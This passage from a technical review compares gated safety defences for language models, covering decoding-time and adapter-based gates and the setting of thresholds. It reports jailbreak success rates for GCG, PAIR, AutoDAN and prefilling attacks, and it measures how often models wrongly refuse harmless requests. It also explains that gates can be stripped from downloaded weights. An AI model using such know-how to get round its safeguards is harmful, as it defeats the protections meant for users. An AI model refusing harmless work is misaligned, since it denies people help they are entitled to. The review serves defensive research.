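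| Llama 3.1, SSD | 0 | 4 | 4.8 | 69.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1, NGSD | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 78.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3, none | 0 | 26 | 2.7 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3, SafeDecoding | 2 | 16 | 13.3 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, SSD | 0 | 22 | 0.9 | 93.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3, NGSD | 0 | 8 | 1.2 | 93.3 | 45.1 |

The clearest gain is against prefilling on Vicuna and Llama 3.1, where intervening throughout the reply matters most. SafeDecoding fails there partly because its expert was not trained to recover from a harmful opening, so Shen and colleagues also ran SafeDecoding with NGSD's small expert. On Vicuna, GCG then succeeded against SafeDecoding 92% of the time and the 20-token prefilling attack 58.5%. Against NGSD with the same expert, the rates were 4% and 3.9%, so a better expert alone does not explain the improvement.

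NGSD also preserved more mathematical ability than SafeDecoding on all three models. Shen and colleagues say SafeDecoding lost ability partly because it corrects every token in the same way. The original method corrects only two tokens, and it is unclear which version they ran.

NGSD's lead over SSD is less certain. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested SSD on Vicuna and reported that GCG attacks succeeded 10% of the time, PAIR 18% and prefilling 10.3%, all much lower than in Shen and colleagues' rerun. The two teams used the same expert design, so the settings or the attack prompts may explain the gap. NGSD's figures are still lower than SSD's original ones, but by a smaller margin. The GCG and PAIR attacks were each tested with 50 prompts, so the difference on PAIR between NGSD's 6% and SafeDecoding's 4% is a single reply.

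For a model that is already well trained, Self-Reminder is a simpler method that is also worth trying. It only adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to answer responsibly. On Qwen3, it reduced the success rate of PAIR to 14% and of the 20-token prefilling attack to 0.9%, while the model scored 92.8% on mathematics and 45.8% on useful answers. NGSD did better against PAIR but about the same on the other measures, and it needs a second model.

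### More wrongful refusals

Shen and colleagues write that NGSD reduces unsafe output "without increasing false rejection" on models with weaker safety training, such as Vicuna and Llama 3.1. Their own results contradict this if NGSD is compared with the undefended model. The share of harmless but suspicious requests that got useful answers fell from 79.2% to 65.0% on Vicuna, and by a quarter from an already low level on Llama 3.1. It also fell on Qwen3, from 60.0% to 45.1%.

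XSTest, a second test, mixes harmless and harmful prompts and counts both wrongful refusals and full compliance with harmful requests as errors. NGSD raised the error rate from 14.0% to 18.2% on Vicuna, from 15.6% to 21.8% on Llama 3.1 and from 13.6% to 15.8% on Qwen3. NGSD should have reduced the base models' compliance with harmful requests, so the increase probably comes from wrongful refusals.

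NGSD had mixed results against the other defences. It gave more useful answers than SafeDecoding on Vicuna but fewer on the other two models. It clearly beat SSD on Llama 3.1 and was about a point behind SSD on the other two models.

Answers to ordinary requests also lost some quality. A language model compared each system's answers to general instructions with SafeDecoding's. On Llama 3.1, it preferred the undefended model's answers 64.6% of the time, NGSD's 53.7% and SSD's 37.0%. On Vicuna, NGSD came much closer to the undefended model, at 64.2% compared with 66.8%. Even at an alpha of 0.1, the expert can change which word is chosen when several are nearly tied, which happens often in open-ended writing.

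Mixing two models can also damage refusals. In one example, SSD repeated the same apology until the output ended. Shen and colleagues explain that changing the token probabilities can stop a model from producing the token that ends its reply. They added a rule, separate from the gate, that detects a refusal phrase and then allows at most 128 more tokens.

### Comparing three gates

Shen and colleagues argue that their running total reacts better than a moving average, which smooths the disagreement over time, or a variant with momentum. They compared the three on Vicuna without the self-rating. At a threshold of 1.0, GCG attacks succeeded 96% of the time with the moving average, 86% with the momentum variant and 4% with NGSD's running total.

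That comparison is misleading because the gates use different scales. Disagreement never exceeds 1, so an ordinary moving average of it can hardly reach a threshold of 1.0. The gate therefore almost never fires, which leaves the model effectively undefended. NGSD's running total can exceed 1. Apart from the reset, it equals tau times a moving average.

If tau was 2, then a threshold of 1.0 for NGSD corresponds to 0.5 for the moving average. With those thresholds, the gates perform alike:

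| Gate | Threshold | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 0.5 | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Momentum | 0.5 | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| NGSD | 1.0 | 4% | 8% | 2% |

AutoDAN is an attack that evolves jailbreak prompts over many generations. At 50 prompts per attack, the moving average and the momentum gate each let through 8 of 150 attacks, and NGSD's gate let through 7.

NGSD's gate held up better when the threshold varied, with no attack succeeding more than 8% of the time at any of the three settings. This makes it easier to set up, but the experiment did not measure how much each gate reduced helpfulness. A gate that intervened at every token might have scored just as well. Anyone choosing between these gates would need to compare how often attacks succeed against each one when both interfere equally often with harmless replies.

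### A cheap gate in an expensive system

Updating the running total takes almost no computation, and measuring the disagreement takes about 0.07 milliseconds per token. But NGSD can't measure disagreement until both models have computed their probabilities, so the expert runs at every token, even when the gate doesn't trigger. The gate saves only the work of combining the two models, which is a small part of the total computation.

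In a speed test on 50 prompts, half of them attacks, NGSD spent 5.5 seconds on intervention and SSD spent 31.6. Overall, though, NGSD was only slightly faster, generating 17.8 tokens per second to SSD's 17.0. Shen and colleagues did not report the undefended model's speed, so their figures don't show how much NGSD slows generation. The self-rating adds a further delay because the base model has to write out its four scores before replying.

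The system runs the expert throughout the reply even when the expert can do very little. For a prompt with a low rating, alpha is 0.1, so the expert only adjusts near-ties between tokens. Skipping the expert for those prompts would save most of the extra computation, but it would make the self-rating a request-level gate. A harmful request with a low rating would then have no protection beyond the base model's own training.

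### A signal from two small models

SecDecoding, a method from Wang, Liu and colleagues, compares two small models of the same size, an ordinary one and a copy fine-tuned for safety, rather than a large model and a small one. A lack of mathematical knowledge should affect both small models similarly, so the difference between them mostly reflects the safety training. This difference is a cleaner signal than the disagreement in NGSD, but it requires running a third model.

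The method subtracts the ordinary model's raw token scores, called logits, from the safety-tuned model's scores, multiplies the difference by alpha and adds the result to the large model's logits. Alpha changes at each token:

α = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here d measures how much the two small models differ on a list of words typical of refusals, and t is the position in the reply. Alpha is close to zero when the models agree on those words. For a given difference, alpha halves about every 14 tokens.

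A small difference in probability can have a large effect, because adding to a logit multiplies the ratio between probabilities. Suppose the safety training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.10 to 0.20 and leaves "Sure" unchanged. At the first token, d is 0.10 and alpha is about 6.3. This multiplies the large model's odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by 2^6.3, or about 80. If the large model had given "Sure" 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.02, "Sorry" would become the more likely of the two.

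Wang, Liu and colleagues tested SecDecoding against seven kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 68% to 1% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and from 90% to 12% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had lost its safety training. With SafeDecoding, the rates were 13% and 71%. But the judge counted any reply containing a standard refusal phrase as safe, and SecDecoding promotes such phrases. A reply that apologised and then gave the harmful information would count as safe.

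On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, the method hardly affected scores for general helpfulness and knowledge. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 51.9% to 43.2%. The paper also reports near-perfect protection for GPT-3.5, using the five most likely tokens that OpenAI's API reveals. However, the attack success rates for GPT-3.5 are identical to those for Qwen2 on all five attacks, both with no defense and with SecDecoding. This looks like a copying error, so the GPT-3.5 result is not good evidence that the method works through an API.

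SecDecoding slowed the two largest models to 68% and 32% of their normal speed. With speculative decoding, in which the small safety expert drafts tokens for the large model, the speeds rose to 151% and 100%. But the undefended models ran without speculative decoding, so SecDecoding would probably slow down a system that already uses it.

SecDecoding returns permanently to ordinary decoding once alpha falls below one millionth. On a harmless request this can happen almost immediately, which protects the quality of the answer. But if a reply starts out harmless and turns harmful later, SecDecoding may already have returned to ordinary decoding, whereas NGSD keeps measuring disagreement until the reply ends.

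### Training a gate on whole answers

None of these methods trains its gate on examples of when to intervene. Shen and colleagues considered a small classifier for NGSD but rejected it, partly because labeling individual tokens is expensive. *DLLG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid token labels in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether a whole answer is correct.

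The system combines several specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for code. Each specialist first answers about 24,000 training questions, and each answer gets a label of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The gate then reads a reference answer to each question and learns to predict, at every token, each specialist's label from the specialists' hidden activations. During use, the system multiplies each specialist's logits by the gate's prediction for that specialist and adds up the results to choose the next token.

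The label is the same at every position, so the gate can't learn from it which token needed which specialist. Instead, the gate learns to estimate how likely each specialist is to answer correctly, given the text so far. This estimate can change during a reply. In one programming example, the mathematics model had more weight during the reasoning about the problem, and the code model had more weight once the program began.

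With three specialists of 1.5 billion parameters, DLLG averaged 49.6% over eight benchmarks. The best single specialist averaged 41.0%, equal weighting 46.6%, and the best router that chose one specialist per question 48.3%. Choosing again at every token therefore added only 1.3 points over the best router. Every specialist has to run at every token, and the gate contains its own language model with 0.5 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler network, the average fell to 48.2%, slightly below the router's.

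Li and colleagues did not test DLLG on safety. Labels for training a safety gate would be available, because developers already judge whole answers as harmful or harmless, though less reliably than a computer checks arithmetic. The training text is a bigger obstacle, because DLLG's gate learns only from good reference answers, and a safety gate trained the same way would have no examples of a harmful reply in progress. Its developers would have to add harmful replies, cut off at different points, to teach the gate when the safety expert should take over.

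## Gates inside the network

NGSD runs a complete second model at every token. An internal gate avoids most of that extra computation because its safety expert is usually a small addition to the base model. The gate controls how much that addition affects the output.

The most common addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of learned numbers. To train an adapter, developers leave a table, W, unchanged and learn a correction, ΔW, which they store as two much thinner tables. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one attention table has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. A typical adapter for it has 65,536. Corrections this small can still make the model behave very differently, for example by refusing every request.

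### One adapter that complies and one that refuses

MoGU, a 2024 design by Du and colleagues, puts two adapters in every layer. The team collected 300 harmless and 300 harmful instructions, with a compliant answer and a refusal for each. They trained one adapter, the "glad responder", to comply with the harmful instructions, and the other, the "unwilling responder", to refuse the harmless ones. Both adapters are deliberately too extreme to use alone.

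A router in each layer then reads the activations and produces two weights between 0 and 1. The layer's output is a weighted mix:

output = w_glad × o_glad + w_unwill × o_unwill

Here o_glad and o_unwill are the outputs the layer would give with each adapter. Suppose one number in the output is 2.0 with the glad adapter and −1.0 with the unwilling adapter. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.7, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.7. Later layers receive these mixed numbers, so the two responders are combined long before the model chooses a word.

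Du and colleagues trained the routers last, with everything else frozen. The training rewarded helpful answers to harmless instructions and refusals of harmful ones. It also penalised the router unless one weight was close to 1 and the other close to 0. When the team removed this penalty, the average attack success rate on Vicuna rose from 2.4% to 33.4%.

MoGU mixes the adapters only for the first five tokens of a reply, and the base model writes the rest. Across five kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 46.6% to 3.2% on Vicuna and from 70.6% to 11.0% on Falcon, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. A separate classifier that read only the text of each request and blocked suspicious requests left the rate on Vicuna at 16.2%.

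Du and colleagues reported that Vicuna with MoGU refused 2.05% of harmless instructions, but this is probably a misprint, because no whole number of replies out of 800 gives that percentage. A rate of 20.50%, or 164 replies, would fit. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested MoGU again in *MoGUv2* and found a rate of 22.88%, compared with 5.75% for the undefended model. MoGU therefore seems to have made Vicuna refuse harmless instructions far more often than the first paper suggested.

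MoGU v2 puts routers only in the later half of the network, where classifiers trained on each layer's activations consistently did well at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones. This cut the added parameters for Llama 2 from 273 million to 141 million. MoGU v2 also adds small adapters to other parts of the attention mechanism and trains them together with the routers, so that the activations can adapt to the routers as well.

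The new version stopped attacks about as well as the old one on Vicuna (an attack success rate of 2.8%, compared with 2.4%) and better on Falcon (6.6%, compared with 10.7%). The larger gain was in reducing over-refusal, shown in the table as the percentage of replies to harmless instructions that contained refusal phrases.

| Model | Undefended | MoGU | MoGU v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.75 | 22.88 | 6.75 |
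| Llama 2 7B | 17.88 | 21.38 | 14.00 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.13 | 31.00 | 10.50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.88 | 17.50 | 11.75 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3.38 | 14.75 | 13.63 |

On the two smallest models in the table, the rate was still more than twice that of the undefended model.

### Soft and hard switching

MoGU's gate is a soft switch, because its weights can take any value between 0 and 1. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper from August, describes a simpler one with a single safety adapter. The gate reads the prompt once and produces a number, g, from 0 to 1. Each adapted layer then turns its input, h, into

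h′ = (W + gΔW)h

This expression can also be written as (1 − g) × Wh + g × (W + ΔW)h, a weighted mix of the ordinary layer's output, Wh, and the cautious layer's output, (W + ΔW)h. At g = 0 the model is exactly the base model, and at g = 1 the adapter has its full effect.

A hard switch allows only those two extremes:

g = 1 if the score is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

A hard switch with a threshold of 0.5 leaves the safety adapter off for a request that scores 0.45 and applies it fully to one that scores 0.55. A soft switch would apply 45% of the adapter to the first request and 55% to the second, so a small error in the score changes the layer's output only slightly.

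As a soft gate strengthens the adapter, the first word of the reply switches at some point from "Sure" to "Sorry", and most of the answer follows from that word. A soft gate therefore has a threshold too, but it can vary between requests, and no developer has chosen it. A hard gate is easier to audit because it leaves the model unchanged for every request below its threshold, whereas a soft gate slightly alters the model for every harmless request that scores above 0.

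### Predicting whether the model will comply

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a hard switch called SafeSwitch in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. A harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that complies, so the gate multiplies the estimates of two probes, one for the probability that the request is harmful and one for the probability that the model will comply. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the gate leaves the base model to refuse in its own way. If the second estimate is 0.8 instead, the score is 0.72 and the gate fires.

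The harm probe is most accurate just before the model starts to write, because the model's own words only add noise. The compliance probe improves once the answer has begun. After three tokens, the combined gate on Llama 3.1 had an F1 score above 90%. This score combines the share of harmful answers that the gate catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

When the gate fires, it turns on a refusal head. A language model's head is the last table in the network, which converts the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Han and colleagues trained a correction to the head on refusals that GPT-4 had written, each with an explanation:

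token scores = (T + T_R)H if the gate's score is above 0.5, and TH otherwise

T is the ordinary head, T_R is the correction and H is the final activations. The rest of the network stays the same, so the system can reuse the computation it has already done on the prompt. The head also made refusals more informative. On Llama 3.1, the share of refusals that gave a detailed reason or a suggestion rose from 33% to 70%.

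The results for Yi-1.5-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, show what the gate adds to the refusal head. Lower scores are better on SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, which are sets of harmful requests, and higher scores are better in the other three columns.

| Version of Yi-1.5-6B | SORRY-Bench, answered (%) | TrustLLM, answered (%) | Harmless but suspicious requests, answered (%) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
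|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 75.4 | 37.3 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 43.8 |
| Refusal head always on | 1.7 | 1.6 | 24.5 | 10.1 | 36.6 |
| Refusal head with gate | 8.3 | 10.7 | 56.5 | 21.3 | 44.2 |

Without a gate, the refusal head stopped nearly all harmful answers but made the model much less useful. The gate let through 6.7 percentage points more of the SORRY-Bench requests and 9.1 points more of the TrustLLM requests, but it restored almost all of the model's general ability and about 60% of the lost answers to harmless requests. The gated model still answered about 20 fewer of every 100 suspicious-looking harmless requests than the original model did.

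Two of the gated model's scores, 56.5 and 21.3, are identical to those of another defence in the same comparison, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt. One of the rows may contain a copying error. The 9-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Yi show a similar pattern without the identical scores, so the general conclusion probably holds.

The protection is likely to be weaker on unfamiliar requests, because Han and colleagues trained the system on requests from the benchmarks they tested it on. Their fairest test used Llama 3.1 with a refusal head trained only on SORRY-Bench, which also supplied the harmful examples for the probes. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 58.1% to 13.3% on SORRY-Bench, and from 19.2% to 8.9% on TrustLLM, which neither the gate nor the head was trained on.

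### A safety setting that the operator can change

SafeSwitch's operator can move the threshold but cannot change how strongly the refusal head acts. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a gate in *UpSafe℃* with one setting that affects both the choice of expert and the sharpness of the choice. They made it in four steps:

1. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and picked the three layers where it best separated harmful from harmless requests.
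2. In each of these layers, they made three copies of the feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. The copies became safety experts, and a router scores them against the original block.
3. They trained the copies and the router on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, while the original block was off.
4. They froze all the blocks and trained only the router, adding 915 harmless requests, so that it would favour the original block for those.

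The operator's setting, called the safety temperature or τ (tau), runs from 0 to 1. It is unrelated to the tau in NGSD. It adds (0.5 − τ)C to the original block's score and (τ − 0.5)C/3 to each safety expert's score, where C is a constant. A high setting therefore favours the safety experts. The system then divides every score by

1.5^(1 − |2τ − 1|) − 1 + δ

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the divisor is about 0.5, and the router can mix several blocks. At 0 or 1 it is close to zero, which magnifies the differences between scores until one block gets nearly all the weight. The setting thus produces a soft switch in the middle of its range and a hard one at either end.

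At 0.5, the share of safe replies to a set of jailbreaks rose from 65.2% to 90.8% on Llama 3.1, and the model answered as many harmless XSTest prompts as before. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, safe replies rose from 40.4% to 72.4%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 96.4% to 82.0%. Sun and colleagues used a lenient standard for safety, counting a reply as safe unless the judge gave it the worst of five harm ratings.

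Raising the setting from 0.5 to 1 hardly affected general ability. Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.2% to 70.9%, and its mathematics score fell by one point. The safety experts evidently handle ordinary tasks nearly as well as the original blocks, so the main benefit of routing around them is fewer refusals of harmless requests.

A low setting can remove most of the protection. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a reasoning model outlined an attack on a utility company's software with the setting at 0.1 but refused the same request at 1. Operators should therefore not let users change the setting.

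UpSafe's internal safety experts are also unusually large. Its routers have only about 49,000 parameters on Llama 3.1, but the copied blocks add 1.6 billion, a fifth of the model's original size.

### Keeping the activations unchanged

An adapter inside the network changes the activations that the gate reads. CLEAR therefore processes the prompt twice, first with the adapter off to compute g and then with the adapter at strength g. The second pass adds a delay that grows with the length of the prompt.

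Apple's Disentangled Safety Adapters avoid the second pass. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* that their adapters read the base model's activations at every layer but never write to them. One adapter classifies the request. Another computes its own token scores, which meet the base model's scores only at the end:

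token scores = λ × base model's scores + (1 − λ) × adapter's scores

If the classifier labels a request safe, λ (lambda) is 1 and the base model answers alone. Otherwise, λ drops to a value the developer has chosen, which can be as low as 0. The decision to intervene is therefore binary, but the intervention can be a mix of the two models.

Krishna and colleagues also measured how much their adapter gained from the base model's activations by comparing it with a separate guard classifier of the same size, 25 million parameters. They used AUC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. On unsafe requests, the adapter scored 0.93 and the separate classifier 0.90. On false statements in summaries, they scored 0.88 and 0.61. A linear probe on the activations did no better than the separate classifier on unsafe requests, so access to the activations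 was not enough by itself.

The team then tested the whole system on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model with no explicit safety training, using two benchmarks. StrongREJECT measures how specific and convincing a model's harmful answers are, and MT-Bench measures the quality of its ordinary conversation.

| Defence | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training with LoRA | 93% | 90% |
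| Side adapter always on, best setting | 45% | 91% |
| Same adapter with gate, full strength | 93% | 98% |

The last two rows use the same adapter. When it was always on, the developers had to keep it weak, because at full strength it quickly made conversation worse. With a gate, they could apply it at full strength to only the requests the classifier flagged. The whole system added less than 2% to the computation.

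Some of the 93% may reflect poor answers rather than careful ones, since StrongREJECT also gives low scores to harmful answers that are useless. A user whose harmless request sets off the gate also gets a worse answer, because the adapter that takes over is worse at conversation than the base model. A larger adapter, which duplicates the last two layers of the network, reduced the StrongREJECT score by 83% with no visible loss on MT-Bench and added less than 8% to the computation.

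### How much CLEAR's gate contributes

The CLEAR team compared their gated adapter with an always-on adapter of the same size and with full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights. All three used the same dataset of about 260,000 examples. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. The figures are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Version | HarmBench attack success | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Wrongful refusals (XSTest) | MMLU |
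|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.25 | 75.06 | 2.80 | 66.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 66.34 | 10.80 | 63.86 |
| Adapter always on | 0.00 | 66.72 | 6.40 | 64.18 |
| CLEAR | 0.50 | 73.46 | 4.80 | 63.62 |

CLEAR kept most of the mathematical ability that the other methods lost, with almost no reduction in safety. But it did not protect general knowledge and had the lowest MMLU score of the four. On the smaller Gemma 2, the gated adapter also refused 9.6% of harmless requests, compared with 4.4% for the always-on adapter.

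The Qwen2.5 results also cast doubt on how much the gate contributed. On the smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, harmful prompts scored on average only 0.09 higher than harmless ones, so the adapter's strength was nearly the same for both. Yet HarmBench attack success fell from 22.50% to 0.25%, and the GSM8K score rose slightly. An always-on adapter might have done just as well on that model, but the team did not report results for one. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) cautions in its title that detecting harmful inputs does not validate a model's behaviour. The Qwen result is the reverse case, with good behaviour despite poor detection.

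A builder can check whether the gate is helping by running the same adapter at a fixed strength equal to the gate's average score. If safety and usefulness stay the same, the gate is adding nothing.

### Choosing an internal gate

The clearest advantage of these gates is their small size. CLEAR adds 5.5 million parameters to Llama 3, about 2 million of them in the gate, whereas Llama Guard 3, a popular external guard classifier, has 8 billion. If the gate is a linear classification head, developers can also prove some facts about its decisions.

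An internal gate can also use the base model's representation of what a request means, including an intention that the wording disguises. The benefit depends on how much of that meaning the model captures. In the CLEAR tests, the gate's AUC was 0.78 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.96 on the 7-billion-parameter version.

The gate shares the base model's weaknesses for the same reason. Han and colleagues sorted harmful requests into 45 categories and found that their probes were generally least accurate where the base model complied most often, which is where it most needs a gate. A separate classifier trained on other data might detect harmful requests that the base model misses, so a builder who can run both has a good reason to combine them.

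An internal gate needs access to the weights, and the builder has to repeat the work for each new base model, because a probe trained on one model's activations does not work on another's. Training CLEAR for Llama 3 took just over five hours on one powerful processor, about as long as full fine-tuning. Choosing the layers can be harder. When Sun and colleagues scanned reasoning models that had learned from a larger model's answers, they got less consistent results, so they used the layers they had found in the corresponding ordinary models. A gate that takes only text as input can be used with a new model unchanged, though its threshold may need to be rechecked.

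Anyone who holds the weights can remove the gate. Most of these designs preserve the base model's ability by leaving its original weights intact, so removing the gate restores the original model, with whatever safety training it had. MoGU's files also include an adapter trained to comply with harmful requests. Removing a gate requires no training, while undoing the safety training in a model's weights requires some, though Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples were enough to weaken it significantly. An internal gate therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but in a model released for download, it protects only the people who leave it in place.

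## Setting the threshold

Every gate needs a threshold, whether it sits in front of the models or inside one. The best setting depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and on how rare harmful requests are.

### A firing rule from two costs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a classifier that may decline to decide. In Chow's model, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises, wrong decisions and declining carry separate penalties, and the classifier should decline whenever the expected penalty for deciding is higher than the penalty for declining.

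A gate faces a similar choice, except that it passes the request to a more cautious model instead of declining it. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the gate stays quiet, the expected cost is p × M. If it fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The gate should therefore fire when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

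p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the gate should fire when the probability that a request is harmful is above 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the gate should fire above 0.01, even though about 99 in 100 requests near that threshold are harmless.

This version of the rule assumes that a harmful request does no damage once the gate has caught it. But the fallback model may still give an attacker some help. If K is the harm the fallback model does, firing the gate prevents only M − K, and the threshold becomes F / (F + M − K). With F at 1, M at 99 and K at 50, the threshold doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. As K approaches M, switching models prevents almost no harm but still inconveniences honest users, so the threshold approaches 1.

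A system can also apply Chow's rule at every token. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) derives it for a small model that can hand over to a larger one. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong token and a fixed loss, say 0.3, to a handover. It estimates the small model's chance of being wrong as 1 minus the probability of its most likely token, so the small model hands over whenever that probability is below 0.7. This works for accuracy but not for safety, which needs a separate estimate of harm because a model can assign a high probability to the next token in a dangerous answer.

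### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its gate catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gate fires | 99 | 9,999 |
| Gate stays quiet | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The gate flags 10,098 requests, of which 99 are harmful, so about 99 of every 100 flags are false. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of the same gate's flags would be correct.

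The gate raises about 101 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, so it is still worth having if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible if the harm is a biological weapon and a false alarm only means a slightly worse answer. But if the company suspended every account after one flag, it would suspend about a hundred honest users for each attacker.

Reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the flags far more than catching the last harmful request does. If the gate caught all 100 harmful requests, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false flags, and one flag in 11 would then be right.

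Rarity also changes the meaning of a score. Suppose a developer trains a gate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the gate gives a message a score of 0.9. In the training mix, that means odds of 9 to 1 that the message is harmful. In traffic where the odds start at 1 to 9,999, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. To reach a true probability of 1%, the message would need a score of about 0.99. A developer who used the 0.01 from Chow's rule as this gate's threshold would flag far too many messages.

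Even after this correction, the scores may not be accurate probabilities. A more dependable method is to try several thresholds on the calibration set, measure both error rates at each, and work out how much harm those errors would do in real traffic. The table shows the results for an invented gate and the same million requests, with harm expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 10,000 |
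|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 9,999 | 10,099 | 10,999 | **19,999** |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2,000 | 2,500 | **7,000** | 52,000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 200 | **2,200** | 20,200 | 200,200 |

Each threshold is the best choice for one of the three penalties. Deciding which column applies is hard because nobody can say with confidence how many times a biologist must be inconvenienced to equal the harm of one assisted attack.

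Some developers limit how often the gate may fire instead of deciding how heavily to penalize each switch. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, the best rule for any given rate of switching to a second model is also the best rule for some fixed penalty per switch. A company that decides to switch no more than 1% of its traffic has therefore set a penalty implicitly, even if it hasn't calculated it.

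### Sending doubtful cases to a larger classifier

A second, more accurate classifier can check the requests flagged by one that uses less compute, as in OpenAI's monitor for Codex. In the example of a million requests, the second classifier would process only 10,098. If it confirmed 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed 2% of the rest, the system would catch 94 harmful requests and raise 200 false alarms. About a third of its flags would be correct instead of one in a hundred, but it would miss five more harmful requests. The 2% is probably optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second classifier are those the first one misclassified.

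This arrangement can't recover a harmful request that the first classifier confidently passed. An alternative is to send every doubtful case to the larger classifier, whether or not the small one flagged it. The simplest measure of doubt is the small classifier's own uncertainty, so requests are sent on when their score is near 0.5 rather than near 0 or 1. But *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the small classifier's uncertainty doesn't show whether the larger one would do better.

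The 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier, classified the same labelled examples. Each example then got a new label, which was 1 if the small classifier was wrong and the large one was right, and 0 otherwise. The router, a small neural network, learned to predict this new label from the small classifier's hidden activations. Few examples had the label 1, so the training set also included seven paraphrases of each original example.

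A router that always chose correctly would need the large classifier for 5.27% of one test set. Its F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, would be 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small classifier alone and 0.71 for the large one alone. Perfect routing beats the large classifier because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

The real router was much less precise. Over six test sets, it sent 19.7% of cases to the large classifier and reached an average F1 of 0.755, which matched the large classifier alone (about 0.75) and beat the small one alone (0.672). It was also better than the uncertainty method at identifying the cases worth sending to the large classifier, with a routing F1 of 0.50 against 0.35.

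F1 fixes the relative weight of false positives and false negatives, which may not suit a safety gate. The results for one set of 1,689 conversations, 282 of them harmful, show differences that are lost in the average.

| System | Harmful cases caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Router with Llama Guard 3 8B | 64.5% | 84.3% |
| Router with Granite Guardian 8B | 71.0% | 82.5% |

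With the larger Llama Guard, the router removed about 55 of 89 false alarms but missed about five more harmful conversations. On this test set, routing is not worthwhile if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. In traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the same error rates would give about two more misses and 39,000 fewer false alarms per million requests. Routing would then be worthwhile unless a miss were more than about 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm. With Granite Guardian, a different large classifier, the results improved for both false alarms and misses, so the choice of second classifier matters as much as the routing.

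Lee and colleagues fixed both the harmfulness threshold and the routing threshold at 0.5. Someone using the system could probably do better by choosing the two together, based on how serious each kind of error would be.

The team also had to rerun every experiment after a reader reported a formatting error, though the main conclusions still held. Their code had added a placeholder reply, the word "None", to many training examples that consisted only of a user's message, and the small classifier had scored the placeholder instead of the message. A second error, a duplicated marker at the start of the input, had by itself changed the small classifier's average F1 from 0.672 to 0.680. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore check that the calibration examples reach the gate in the same format as live requests.

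### Starting from a risk budget

A developer who can't quantify the harm of a miss may still be able to say how much loss is acceptable. Overman and Bayati's method, Conformal Arbitrage, takes this acceptable loss as a risk budget and uses a calibration set to find the threshold that keeps losses within it. The method chooses between a primary model, which the developer wants to use as often as possible because it is more helpful or cheaper, and a guardian, which is safer or more accurate. The guardian can also be a person or a fixed rule.

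The method needs a list of possible answers to each request, and the primary gives every answer a score. The score gap is the distance between its highest score and its second highest. A large gap means that the primary strongly prefers one answer. The threshold, λ (lambda), is the gap above which the primary may act alone:

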